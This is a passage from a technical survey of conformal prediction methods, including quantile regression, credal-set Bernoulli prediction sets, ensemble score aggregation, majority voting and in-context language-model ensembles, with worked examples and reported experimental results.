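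Quantile regression made a much greater difference on the large datasets at high coverage. At 99% coverage on facebook_2, its intervals averaged 30.9 wide, about a quarter of the width with Laplace scaling. A scaled score multiplies every predicted spread by the same factor, and the few posts with very large errors raise that factor for all the others. A quantile network can learn which posts have a long upper tail and widen only those intervals, and only upwards.

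On small datasets the comparison reversed. The yacht dataset has 308 examples, which left about 139 for training. Only about one of these is likely to fall in the two 0.5% tails combined, so the network has very little data for learning the ends of a 99% interval. Its intervals were 18.65 wide, against 7.22 with Laplace scaling. At 90%, quantile regression gave wider intervals than Laplace scaling on all six datasets. At 99%, its intervals were narrower on the three datasets with more than 10,000 examples and wider on the three with fewer than 1,000. Tailor and colleagues reused the ordinary network's training settings and did not tune the quantiles, so they expect that quantile regression could do better.

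### Full conformal prediction with one trained network

Splitting a small dataset leaves the network less data to train on and few scores for setting the threshold. With about 139 calibration scores, the 99% threshold is simply the largest score. Full conformal prediction avoids the split but requires training a new network for every candidate answer. Tailor and colleagues approximate it with a network trained once on all the data.

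Take a new input x with prediction f(x) and a candidate answer y. Adding the pair (x, y) to the training data would pull the weights slightly towards it. A single approximate Newton step estimates how far, using the same φ and H as before. Treating the network as linear in its weights near the trained ones, the residuals after this imaginary retraining are

- for the new input: (y − f(x)) / (1 + h(x))
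- for training example i: yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − [hᵢ / (1 + h(x))] · (y − f(x))

where hᵢ = φ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(x) measures how strongly the new input affects the prediction for example i. If h(x) = 0.25 and the candidate lies 5 mmHg above the prediction, retraining pulls the prediction up by 1 and leaves a residual of 4.

Every residual is now a linear function of y. The new residual's rank can change only where its absolute value equals that of another residual, and there are finitely many such points. Computing and sorting them gives the prediction set without testing a grid of candidate y values. Tailor and colleagues show that the method amounts to conformalizing the Laplace approximation. In their experiments it worked best with residuals rescaled for each example's leverage.

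On the yacht data at a 90% coverage target, this method gave an average width of 1.59, against 2.55 for the plain split procedure and 2.27 with Laplace scaling. Coverage was 87.4%, within the range expected from chance with so few examples. At a 99% target, the width was 6.92 and coverage was 99.0%. But the method lacks the guarantee of full conformal prediction because its retraining is only approximate. On the protein data, coverage fell to 87.5%, 93.0% and 98.2% at targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, well outside the range expected from chance.

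A variant restores the guarantee by training the network on one part of the data and applying the full conformal procedure to a linear version of the network on the other part. On the protein data, its 90% intervals were 12.66 wide, slightly wider than those from Laplace scaling with an ordinary split. It did better with a large image network on 3,686 photographs, where the task was to predict the four coordinates of a box around a pet's face. At a 90% target, its regions had 40% of the volume of the plain split regions at about the same coverage. Because volume is the product of the four widths, each interval was about 20% narrower on average.

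The computation needed to invert H grows with the cube of the number of weights. Tailor and colleagues used the full matrix only for their small networks and restricted it to the last layer for the photographs. The method avoids retraining, but it computes new residuals for every input, so prediction takes more computation than with a fixed threshold. Other methods that avoid a held-out calibration set train several networks on resampled data.

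### Neighbours in place of an ensemble

The spread can also be estimated from the training data around an input, without any uncertainty estimate from the network. Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models*, tested this on a model for fusion experiments, in which X-rays compress a small fuel capsule. Uneven compression spoils the experiment, and the model infers two measures of it, the mode 1 and mode 2 asymmetries, from an X-ray image of the capsule. It is a diffusion model, which generates a different answer each time it runs. It was trained on 90,000 simulated images, and another 2,630 were split equally between calibration and testing.

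One score divided the residual by the standard deviation of 30 answers from the model. The other divided it by the spread of the true answers for the 30 most similar training images. To find those images, the method reduced each image to six numbers and used a Gaussian process to learn how much each number matters for the prediction. The spread was the standard deviation of the true answers, divided by the median of that standard deviation over the training set. The general formula adds a constant γ, which works like β above, to the denominator.

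| Score | Mode 2: median width (middle half) | Mode 2 coverage | Mode 1: median width (middle half) | Mode 1 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual | 0.152 (constant) | 89.8% | 0.121 (constant) | 89.8% |
| Spread of 30 answers | 0.144 (0.119–0.174) | 90.5% | 0.112 (0.079–0.141) | 89.0% |
| Neighbours, average of 30 answers | 0.152 (0.126–0.179) | 88.4% | 0.113 (0.084–0.140) | 88.6% |
| Neighbours, average of 3 answers | 0.179 (0.149–0.211) | 90.0% | 0.143 (0.105–0.177) | 90.2% |

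With 30 answers, the two scales gave similar widths, and the model's own spread had a slight advantage on mode 2. The coverage differences are too small to separate the methods, since chance alone moves each figure by about a percentage point. Both adaptive scores kept coverage stable across input regions. Scaling by neighbours gave somewhat narrower intervals where training images were scarce, and scaling by the model's own spread gave narrower ones where images were plentiful but the model predicted poorly.

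The neighbour scale doesn't depend on how many answers the model generates. But its intervals still narrowed from 0.179 to 0.152 on mode 2 as that number rose from 3 to 30, because averaging more answers made the prediction more accurate. Most of the benefit of repeated runs in that comparison therefore came from centring the intervals on a more accurate prediction.

This experiment tests deep ensembles only indirectly, because all 30 answers come from one set of weights, not from separately trained networks. Much of their spread probably arises because different kinds of unevenness can produce similar X-ray images. Lei-Cramer and colleagues recommend the neighbour scale mainly for models that give the same answer every time or take a lot of computation to run repeatedly. It needs only one network, the original training data and a sensible measure of similarity between inputs.

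## Scores that use the disagreement between networks

The usual classification scores depend only on an ensemble's averaged probabilities, which don't show how much the members disagree. In the earlier example, with the labels cat, dog and fox, network A gives the probabilities (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and network B gives (0.05, 0.94, 0.01). Their average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), the same as for two unsure networks that both give those probabilities.

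The lost information matters if one network is right and the other wrong. Suppose we want 90% coverage and apply APS to the average with a threshold of 0.90. The set always includes "cat" and includes "dog" 82% of the time, because 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.49 = 0.90. It has 1.82 labels on average. If network A's probabilities are correct, the set contains the true label 98% of the time. If network B's are correct, coverage is 0.05 + 0.82 × 0.94, or 82%. With the two unsure networks, coverage is 90% under either network's probabilities.

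### EPICSCORE

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) introduces EPICSCORE, a four-step method that adjusts an existing score for how large that score is likely to be at each input.

1. Train a model and choose any score s(x, y), such as the absolute residual.
2. Split the calibration set in two. On one part, compute the scores of the true answers and fit a Bayesian model that predicts the score from the input. Averaging over that model's posterior gives F(s | x), the predicted probability that the score at x is no higher than s.
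3. Replace the original score with s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x).
4. Compute the usual conformal threshold t for s′ on the other part of the calibration set, and keep every answer with s′ no higher than t.

Suppose the score is the absolute residual of a blood-pressure prediction. For one patient, the Bayesian model puts all its probability on normal errors with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. For another, it splits the probability equally between standard deviations of 2 and 6 mmHg. If t is 0.90, the first patient gets an interval of ±6.6 mmHg and the second gets ±7.7 mmHg, although the expected standard deviation is 4 mmHg for both. If the Bayesian model understates the errors, calibration raises t, perhaps to 0.93, and each interval extends to the 93% point of that patient's predicted distribution of absolute errors.

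In a finite sample, the method guarantees only marginal coverage. Cabezas and colleagues also prove that coverage at each input approaches the target as the calibration set grows without limit. That result assumes that F converges to the true distribution of the score at every input, so it does not contradict the proof that conditional coverage is impossible to guarantee in a finite sample. Once F has converged, no epistemic uncertainty about the scores remains, so the theorem gives no assurance about inputs with little nearby data, which are the reason for modelling epistemic uncertainty.

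The experiments used 13 tabular datasets, with 50 random splits each and a 90% coverage target. The main measure was the interval score, which adds the width of each interval to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, so lower is better. The table shows five of the datasets, all predicted with the same neural network. The version of EPICSCORE shown here models the scores with a second neural network that keeps dropout on during prediction.

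| Dataset | Plain residual | Residual scaled by a second model | Separate thresholds by predicted variance | EPICSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meps19 | 109.8 | 92.4 | 79.2 | 75.1 |
| Superconductivity | 68.2 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.4 |
| Concrete | 54.9 | 58.4 | 61.9 | 51.6 |
| Protein | 19.4 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 |
| Star | 1,053 | 1,295 | 1,093 | 1,064 |

EPICSCORE was much better than the plain residual on most datasets. Its advantage over setting separate thresholds by predicted variance was smaller, with scores ranging from 17% lower on the concrete data to 1% higher on a wine dataset. Since that method adapts to differences in noise without a Bayesian model, much of the improvement over the plain residual probably comes from modelling the noise. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of epistemic uncertainty because it leaves out the same score network with dropout switched off.

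In 2024, Raphael Rossellini and colleagues proposed a method that uses disagreement directly. It starts from quantile regression and widens each interval in proportion to the standard deviation of an ensemble's predicted quantiles. Its interval score was lower than that of ordinary conformalized quantile regression on nine of the 13 datasets, by at most 10%. EPICSCORE's was lower on eleven, by up to 24%. The ensemble members in this comparison were boosted decision trees, so the result is only indirect evidence about networks.

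Cabezas and colleagues tested classification on CIFAR-100 with an 80% coverage target. They fed image features from a pretrained ResNet-34 to a random forest, which was right 47% of the time. When images were grouped by set size, the lowest coverage in any group was 73% for EPICSCORE and 55% for APS. EPICSCORE also gave larger sets to unusual images, while no APS set exceeded 20 labels.

That experiment treats the APS score as a continuous quantity and fits a network to it. Cabezas and colleagues also give a simpler formula for classification:

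s′(x, y) = total of p̄(y′ | x) over all labels y′ whose original score is no higher than that of y

This formula only adds up the averaged probabilities, in the order the original classifier ranks the labels. If the original classifier is the ensemble average, the formula is APS without the random draw and, like APS, ignores disagreement.

### Covering under every network

Javanmardi and colleagues keep the members' predictions separate. They start from a credal set, which is a set of plausible label distributions for one input. For an ensemble, the credal set consists of the members' distributions and every weighted average of them. For networks A and B, it runs from (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) to (0.05, 0.94, 0.01).

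Their method, Bernoulli prediction sets, includes each label k with its own probability bₖ. Let πⱼ(k) be the probability that member j gives label k. For a 90% target, the method solves

minimise Σₖ bₖ, subject to Σₖ bₖ πⱼ(k) ≥ 0.9 for every member j, and 0 ≤ bₖ ≤ 1.

The sum of the bₖ is the expected set size, and each constraint requires 90% coverage if that member's probabilities are correct. Both are linear in the bₖ, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The set also has 90% coverage under any weighted average of the members, because its coverage is then the same weighted average of its coverages under each member.

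For networks A and B the constraints are

- 0.95 b(cat) + 0.04 b(dog) + 0.01 b(fox) ≥ 0.9
- 0.05 b(cat) + 0.94 b(dog) + 0.01 b(fox) ≥ 0.9

Including "fox" adds only 0.01 to the coverage under either network, so the solution leaves it out. If both constraints hold with equality, subtracting one from the other gives b(cat) = b(dog). Their shared value b then satisfies 0.99b = 0.9, so the set includes "cat" and "dog" with probability 0.91 each. The expected size is 1.82, the same as for APS on the average, but coverage is now 90% under both networks.

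For the two unsure networks, the constraints are identical and the solution is APS, which always includes "cat" and includes "dog" 82% of the time. In this example, disagreement shifts some of the inclusion probability from "cat" to "dog" without enlarging the set on average. The random draws are awkward for a user because, when the networks disagree, about 8% of sets contain only "cat", another 8% contain only "dog", and just under 1% are empty. Always including both labels would avoid this, with a set size of 2 and 99% coverage under both networks.

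Removing distributions from a credal set can never increase the expected size of the Bernoulli set, because it only removes constraints. With APS on the average, the expected size can increase. In a three-label example from Javanmardi and colleagues, moving from one credal set to a smaller one inside it cuts the expected size of the Bernoulli set from 2.49 to 2.28 but raises that of the APS set from 2.00 to 2.23.

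### When the truth lies outside the range

The 90% coverage at each input holds if the credal set contains the true label distribution. An ensemble can easily fail to meet this condition, because averaging its members cannot correct an error they all share. If the true probabilities in the example are (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), the Bernoulli set contains the true label with probability 0.91 × 0.60, or about 55%.

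Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, devised a statistical test for a weaker condition, that some weighted average of the members is calibrated. They found that ensembles of deep networks often fail it. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) lets the weights vary by input, since a member may do better in some regions than in others. It describes a calibrated combination as necessary for a valid credal set, but calibration isn't sufficient. A model that ignores the image and always predicts each label's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated, yet its probabilities are wrong for almost every image.

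*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) compared several kinds of credal set with the distribution of labels that human annotators chose on CIFAR-10 and ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The methods whose credal sets contained the human distribution more often usually produced larger sets, which are less informative.

Javanmardi and colleagues tried to guarantee valid credal sets on CIFAR-10. They built a credal set around one classifier's probabilities, large enough to contain the human label distribution for 90% of images. The resulting prediction sets averaged 6.55 of the ten labels. Lowering the requirement to 80% of images cut the average to 1.72. Requiring valid credal sets is stricter than necessary, because a prediction set can cover well even when its credal set does not contain the true label distribution.

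As an alternative, they calibrate the coverage level in the constraints. They replace 0.9 with a number λ and raise it until the sets reach 90% coverage on at least 90% of the calibration images (with the usual small-sample correction). A new input is then guaranteed at least a 90% chance of receiving a set with at least 90% coverage. This guarantee allows marginal coverage as low as 81%, but in the experiments marginal coverage was between 95% and 99%. Checking the coverage for a single image requires its full label distribution, which in practice means asking many people to label it. ChaosNLI, for example, has 100 judgements for each sentence pair.

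The table shows tests of this on three datasets with such annotations. The third, QualityMRI, has 310 scans that radiologists rated for quality. Javanmardi and colleagues trained 20 networks and dropped the eight furthest from the average. Each cell gives the share of inputs whose sets reached 90% coverage, then the average set size.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ChaosNLI | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
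| Bernoulli sets, no calibration | 52%, 1.09 | 61%, 2.00 | 33%, 1.36 |
| APS on the average, no calibration | 48%, 0.99 | 44%, 1.77 | 17%, 1.24 |
| Bernoulli sets, ordinary labels | 34%, 1.09 | 71%, 2.09 | 66%, 1.71 |
| APS on the average, ordinary labels | 56%, 1.01 | 75%, 2.06 | 63%, 1.70 |
| Bernoulli sets, label distributions | 90%, 1.45 | 91%, 2.40 | 94%, 1.93 |
| APS on the average, label distributions | 90%, 1.40 | 91%, 2.39 | 94%, 1.93 |

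Without calibration, the Bernoulli sets covered well on more inputs than APS but were larger. They did not reach 90% coverage on every input, as they would have if the credal sets had been valid, so the networks' range often missed the human distribution. After calibration with label distributions, the two methods were practically the same on all three datasets. After calibration with ordinary labels, the only kind most users have, APS did better on CIFAR-10 and ChaosNLI, although the Bernoulli result on CIFAR-10 varied a lot between splits. So on ordinary test data, using the members' disagreement did not produce better sets than using their average.

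### Does disagreement measure missing knowledge?

One possible reason is that disagreement is a poor measure of what the networks don't know. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example. Inputs are type 0 or type 1, and all the training examples are type 0. Type 0 labels are coin flips, while type 1 labels all equal a hidden bit that is fixed in advance. The uncertainty about type 1 labels is entirely epistemic, since a single type 1 example would reveal the bit, but more type 0 data never reduces it.

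Young then proves that an ensemble's disagreement can vanish while this uncertainty remains. The proof covers networks trained on many simulated datasets to give the best average prediction. In the example, every member learns to answer 50/50 for type 1, so the members agree perfectly. This need not harm a conformal score based on averaged probabilities, because 50/50 is the right answer without knowing the bit, but it would harm a score that divides by the disagreement.

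For models that fit one dataset exactly, a separate result gives the variance between members as α²‖Px‖², where α sets the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the part of the input that the training data leave undetermined. Changing α can therefore make the disagreement as large or small as desired. If the score divides the residual by the members' standard deviation, conformal calibration cancels out this change, because α rescales every standard deviation by the same factor. The change does affect Bernoulli sets, because their constraints depend on the absolute differences between members.

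*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies regression models with random, fixed features and more parameters than training examples. It proves that averaging infinitely many of these models gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between ensemble members is the expected squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one. It therefore measures how much a prediction would change with more capacity, and this generally isn't uncertainty in any standard Bayesian or frequentist sense. Only the last layer of these models is trained, so the proof applies to deep networks only by analogy.

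### Disagreement in larger networks

If disagreement reflects limited capacity, it should shrink as networks grow. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, reported that disagreement collapses in large Bayesian networks, and sometimes also when training data are scarce, where they expected it to rise. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that this happens because a wide network averages over many internal parts, much like an ensemble. When each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble, the members' averages approach the same prediction as these inner ensembles grow, so the disagreement between them goes to zero.

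To test the explicit version, Kirsch took 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and regrouped them into 12 pairs, 8 triples and so on, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them fell and became slightly worse at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. In a second test, widening small networks on MNIST reduced the disagreement between ten of them while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of unfamiliar images still improved slightly, so lower disagreement is not always less useful for ranking inputs.

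Kirsch then extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide MNIST network by learning which weights to keep, and recovered most of the disagreement of a real ensemble. Because the training rewarded sub-networks for being different, this is weaker evidence that the wide network was already averaging over them. Kirsch acknowledges that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

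Later studies found that disagreement declined more gradually. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that it fell as Vision Transformers grew. As ResNets grew, it stayed roughly flat with Monte Carlo dropout and rose with a variational method. More training data usually reduced disagreement along a predictable curve, but typically not to a negligible level.

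Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much averaging lowers the log loss compared with a typical member. They call this reduction, which reflects disagreement between members, the visible part of the avoidable loss. The invisible part is what remains after averaging, including the errors all members share. Across several families of language models, the visible part was proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger has about 17% to 37% less disagreement. The invisible part fell faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable loss. How fast that share grows depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

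Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that in the larger public models, disagreement was better than entropy at identifying the contexts with the most avoidable loss. This is the best evidence here that disagreement contains information a conformal score could use. But it comes from separately trained models, and substitutes that need less compute lose much of the disagreement. Copies that share the first half of training lose about 63% of it. Copies that share most of their training and differ only in small fine-tuned adapters (LoRA) have a quarter to half as much disagreement as copies that retrain all their weights from the same point. When the members are that similar, the credal set is almost a single distribution, and the linear programme gives nearly the same sets as APS applied to the members' average.

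## Combining the scores of several networks

The usual approach is to average the ensemble members' predictions and treat the average as a single model, which keeps the full coverage guarantee. The alternative is to score candidates with each network separately, then merge either the finished prediction sets or the scores used to compute a threshold. Merging finished sets works even when, for example, several hospitals can share their intervals but not their models or patients' data. Credal sets also keep the members separate, but they need a full label distribution from each one.

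### Majority vote

Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, analyse a natural rule that keeps an answer if more than half of the prediction sets contain it. If each set has coverage of at least 1 − α, the merged set is guaranteed coverage of only 1 − 2α, so merging sets built for 90% coverage guarantees only 80%. This is because, on average, at most a share α of the sets miss the true answer. The merged set misses it only when at least half of them do, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most 2α.

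If an odd number K of prediction sets, each with an error rate of at most α, are merged by majority vote, the merged set's error rate is at most 2αK/(K+1), which is 15% for three networks at α = 0.1. Three networks reach this bound if each of the three possible pairs misses together on a different 5% of inputs and no other misses occur. Each network then misses on 10% of inputs, but the majority vote misses on 15%. If the networks always missed on the same inputs, the merged set would have 90% coverage, and if their misses were independent it would have 97.2%.

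Gasparin and Ramdas expect a majority vote over prediction sets to have coverage closer to 1 − α than to 1 − 2α when the sets are exchangeable. The sets from a deep ensemble are exchangeable because its members can go in any order. In a simulation with 20 regressions and a 95% target, the majority vote had 97% coverage.

Another of their results suggests why majority voting can cover too much. If an odd number of intervals have the same width and share at least one value, the vote returns the interval centred on the median prediction. The median is usually more accurate than a single model's prediction, but the width is still based on single models' errors, so the interval covers the true value more often than intended. Averaging the predictions before calibration would instead make the intervals narrower.

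Majority voting can also produce much wider intervals than the best model when the other models are worse. Gasparin and Ramdas predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings with four models and a 95% coverage target. The random forest's intervals were 13.3 wide, the neural network's 32.5, and those of two linear models about 40. The majority vote had 95.1% coverage and a width of 29.5, more than twice that of the random forest. Weighted voting can reduce this problem. *Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) takes its voting weights from the combination of models that predicts best.

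Building each network's prediction sets at 95% coverage guarantees 90% coverage after the vote, as in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025). This makes the combined sets larger than necessary if voting on 90% sets would have reached 90% anyway. Intersecting the sets is riskier, because the guarantee falls to 1 − Kα for K networks that each have error rate α. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) gives the networks different error rates before intersecting their sets. For a total error of 10%, one network might get 8% and another 2%.

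### Merging the scores

A finished prediction set shows whether an answer was included, but not by what margin. *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles* (Ochoa Rivera, Patel and Tewari, 2024) uses the scores themselves. Its method, conformal score aggregation (CSA), gives each candidate answer a vector s of K scores, one per network, and accepts the answer if s falls within a certain region.

1. Compute the score vector of the true answer for each calibration example, and divide these vectors into a small part and a large part. The experiments used 20% and 80%.
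2. On the small part, draw many random directions u with no negative components. Each gives a weighted sum of the scores, u·s. Set a limit q_u on each sum so that 90% of the vectors satisfy all the limits together.
3. For each vector in the large part, find the factor by which all the limits must be multiplied to just admit it: t(s) = the largest value of (u·s)/q_u over all directions.
4. Compute the usual conformal threshold for t on the large part, and keep every candidate whose t is no higher.

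Because the large part is not used to shape the region and t is a single number, t is an ordinary nonconformity score and the ranking argument applies. Using the same data to shape the region and to calibrate t breaks the guarantee. When Ochoa Rivera and colleagues tried this with a 95% target, coverage fell to 85.7% on the Parkinson's data.

Suppose the limits are 0.9 on each of two networks' scores and 1.2 on their sum. A label with scores of 1.0 and 0.1 has t = 1.11, and a label with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 has t = 1.00. With a threshold of 1.05, the prediction set contains only the second label. A plain average would rank the first label higher because its average score is lower (0.55 versus 0.60).

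They tested CSA on ImageNet with three networks, a 90% target, and the version of APS without the random draw.

| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 90.1% | 137.0 |
| VGG-11 alone | 90.2% | 136.1 |
| DenseNet-121 alone | 90.2% | 120.1 |
| Majority vote | 93.8% | 87.3 |
| Best single weighted sum of scores | 89.9% | 46.1 |
| CSA | 90.0% | 34.0 |

CSA beat every alternative in the table, but 34 labels is still a very large set. Dabah and Tirer's single DenseNet-121 averaged 2.7 labels on ImageNet at the same coverage with THR, and 9.6 with APS. Much of the improvement in the table therefore probably comes from repairing a poor score. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline of averaging the three networks' probabilities and computing one score from the result. Ochoa Rivera and colleagues argue that a fixed average ignores differences in how uncertain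 the networks are. This objection is fair for point predictions, but class probabilities already reflect some of those differences.

For regression they combined a linear model, a lasso, a random forest and a neural network, using absolute residuals as scores and a 95% coverage target. On four of the five datasets they highlight, CSA intervals were narrower than those of any single model. On the fifth, pumadyn32nm, the CSA intervals were 2.77 wide, against 1.15 for the neural network alone and 1.24 for the majority vote, and their coverage was only 92.6%.

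Another drawback of combining absolute residuals is that the interval can shrink when the networks disagree, which is when a user would want more caution. Suppose the accepted region limits each of two networks' absolute residuals to 4 mmHg. If both predict a fall of 12 mmHg, the interval runs from 8 to 16. If they predict 10 and 14, only values from 10 to 14 satisfy both limits, so the interval is half as wide. No region built from limits on weighted sums of absolute residuals can widen the interval when the networks disagree.

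A weighted average of scores is simpler than a region. With THR and equal weights, the average of the members' scores is exactly the score of their averaged probability. With APS, the two differ. Suppose network A gives "cat", "dog" and a third label probabilities of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), and network B gives them (0.05, 0.94, 0.01). Without the random draw, the averaged APS scores are 0.970 for "cat" and 0.965 for "dog", while the APS scores of the averaged probabilities are 0.50 and 0.99. Averaging the scores treats the two labels as nearly equal, while averaging the probabilities strongly favours "cat" because its averaged probability is one percentage point higher.

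Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Averaging of Conformity Scores for Classification*, take a weighted average of several conformity scores, choosing the weights that give the smallest prediction sets on average. The scores can come from different networks or be different scores from one network, such as THR and APS. They report smaller sets than with any single score. Their search tries every combination of weights in steps of 0.01. There are 5,151 combinations for three scores but about 4.6 million for five, so the search suits only small ensembles.

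### Choosing members or weights on the calibration set

Choosing ensemble members or weights on the calibration data breaks the coverage guarantee, just as choosing between two models on that data does. A model's threshold can be low because the model is good or because the calibration examples were easy for it, and choosing the smallest sets favours both. If five equally accurate networks made unrelated errors and each had a threshold set on the same 99 calibration points, choosing the one with the narrowest intervals would give about 86% coverage instead of 90%. Real ensemble members make similar errors, so their coverage would fall less.

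*Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) compares this shortcut ("efficiency first") with a "validity first" rule that chooses on one split and computes the threshold on another. Validity first keeps the full coverage guarantee because the choice is fixed before calibration. Under efficiency first, the loss of coverage is limited when there are few candidates and many calibration points. For independent draws, a bound from the 2021 paper, quoted by Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, guarantees about 85.6% coverage for a choice among five models with 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target. For 5,151 weight combinations, it guarantees about 82%, but the actual loss should be much smaller because neighbouring weights give nearly the same scores.

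Liang and colleagues also found a way to avoid the extra split. For each candidate answer y, their method adds the pair (x, y) to the calibration data, chooses the model with the smallest sets on the enlarged data, and includes y if its score falls under that model's threshold. The new example then influences the choice of model just as each calibration example does, which restores exchangeability. With absolute residuals as scores, this needs no search over y, and the set is practically the union of equal-width intervals around the predictions of all models that come close to being chosen.

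They tested the options on protein data with a 90% target, 500 held-out points and 400 quantile regression forests to choose from.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and calibrate on the same data | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Choose and calibrate on separate splits | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Choose with the new example included | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Same data, target raised to offset the worst case | 99.2% | 19.76 |

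Choosing on the calibration set reduced coverage by only two percentage points here, even with 400 candidates. In simulations with 100 held-out points, the loss was much larger and grew with the number of models. Using a separate split made the intervals about 2% wider than they were without one, so it is a safeguard with little downside for anyone with a few hundred calibration points.

Choosing a different network for each input causes a similar problem. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* that picking the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate the coverage guarantee. They restore the guarantee by requiring the selection rule to be stable.

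### Calibrating on points a member did not see

Every method so far needs labelled data that no network trained on. An ensemble can avoid this if each member trains on a bootstrap resample, which is drawn with replacement from the training data. A resample leaves out any given example about 37% of the time, so in an ensemble of 20, about seven members did not train on that example and can score it fairly. Statisticians call this an out-of-bag prediction.

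Kim, Xu and Barber (2020), in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, turn this idea into a method with a guarantee. For each training example i, let μ₋ᵢ be the average of the members that did not train on it, and let Rᵢ = |yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| be its out-of-bag residual. For a new input x, the 90% interval runs

- from the lower 10% point of the n values μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ
- to the upper 10% point of the n values μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

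The usual conformal rounding applies to both points. An older approach centres the interval on the full ensemble's prediction and adds the out-of-bag residuals. It has no guarantee without further assumptions, because each residual leaves out some members of the full ensemble. Using the averages μ₋ᵢ instead of the full ensemble makes the new residual comparable with the old ones.

The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α for independent draws from any distribution, or 80% for a 90% target. Majority vote has the same guarantee, though the proofs are different. The theorem requires the number of ensemble members to be drawn at random from a binomial distribution. No member was trained on the new example, but some were trained on any given training example, and the random number corrects this imbalance. Kim and colleagues expect the randomization to make little difference in large ensembles.

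In experiments on three datasets, coverage was close to the 90% target. Ensembling narrowed the intervals for random forests and, in some cases, for neural networks. Each experiment used only 40 training examples, so the results are weak evidence about large networks. The method trains no additional models, but it has to evaluate every ensemble member on every training example.

An ordinary deep ensemble cannot use this method because every member trains on all the data, so no member can score a training example it hasn't seen. A Bayesian neural network has the same problem, because its posterior depends on every training example. Training the ensemble's members on resamples would solve the problem for ensembles, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made them worse.

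Leaving out fewer examples is a possible compromise, since the guarantee also covers sampling without replacement. If each of ten members trained on a random 80% of the data, each example would be missing from two training sets on average. But about 11% of the examples would be in every member's training set. For those, the method must use a default prediction such as zero, which makes the residual useless. With twenty members, the share drops to about 1%.

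### Several scorers from one language model

Training several large language models for an ensemble is rarely practical. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead builds four scorers from one model by changing the prompt. The task is to pick out the relevant sentences in a document, for example those that answer a question or contain private information. Each scorer's prompt contains two labelled example documents, and the scorer rates every sentence between 0 and 1. The examples are chosen by measures of meaning and diversity for two scorers, by word matching for the third, and at random for the fourth.

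The ensemble averages the four ratings of each sentence, then uses a conformal threshold to choose which sentences to keep. Calibrating the threshold on 100 labelled documents guarantees, with probability 1 − α, that the output keeps at least a chosen share of a document's relevant sentences, here 80%. The full guarantee holds because the ensemble averages the ratings before calibration.

Averaging helps most when the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose a document has two relevant sentences. One scorer rates them 0.2 and 0.8, and another rates them 0.7 and 0.3. To keep both sentences, the threshold must be at most 0.2 for the first scorer and 0.3 for the second. The average ratings are 0.45 and 0.55, so the threshold can rise to 0.45, which removes more irrelevant text if the irrelevant sentences' ratings stay the same. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a Kth scorer can raise the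 lowest average rating among the relevant sentences by at most an amount proportional to 1/K.

They also compared ways of combining the same four scorers, with results averaged over seven datasets. The last column gives the share of sentences removed at an 80% target, where higher is better.

| Rule | Coverage minus target, at 95% | Coverage minus target, at 80% | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
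| One scorer (average of the four) | +0.2 points | +0.3 points | 58.6% |
| Averaged ratings | 0.0 | +0.2 | 71.1% |
| Majority vote | +1.3 | −1.4 | 66.4% |
| Intersection with allocated error rates | +1.7 | +5.5 | 42.6% |
| Union | +4.8 | +15.1 | 36.4% |

In this comparison, which the ImageNet test did not include, averaging first removed more text than majority vote and kept coverage closer to the target. Majority vote fell slightly short at 80%, so its weaker guarantee does have an effect in practice, although the shortfall was far smaller than the worst case.

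Part of the gain comes from asking the model several times. Huang and colleagues averaged four runs of a hand-written prompt without examples. The runs differed only because the model's output is random. They measured how well each method ranked relevant sentences above irrelevant ones using mean average precision, which has a maximum of 1. On legal contracts, one run scored 0.718, four runs 0.818 and the ensemble 0.828, so repetition accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On financial transcripts, the scores were 0.350, 0.397 and 0.516, so the varied examples mattered much more.

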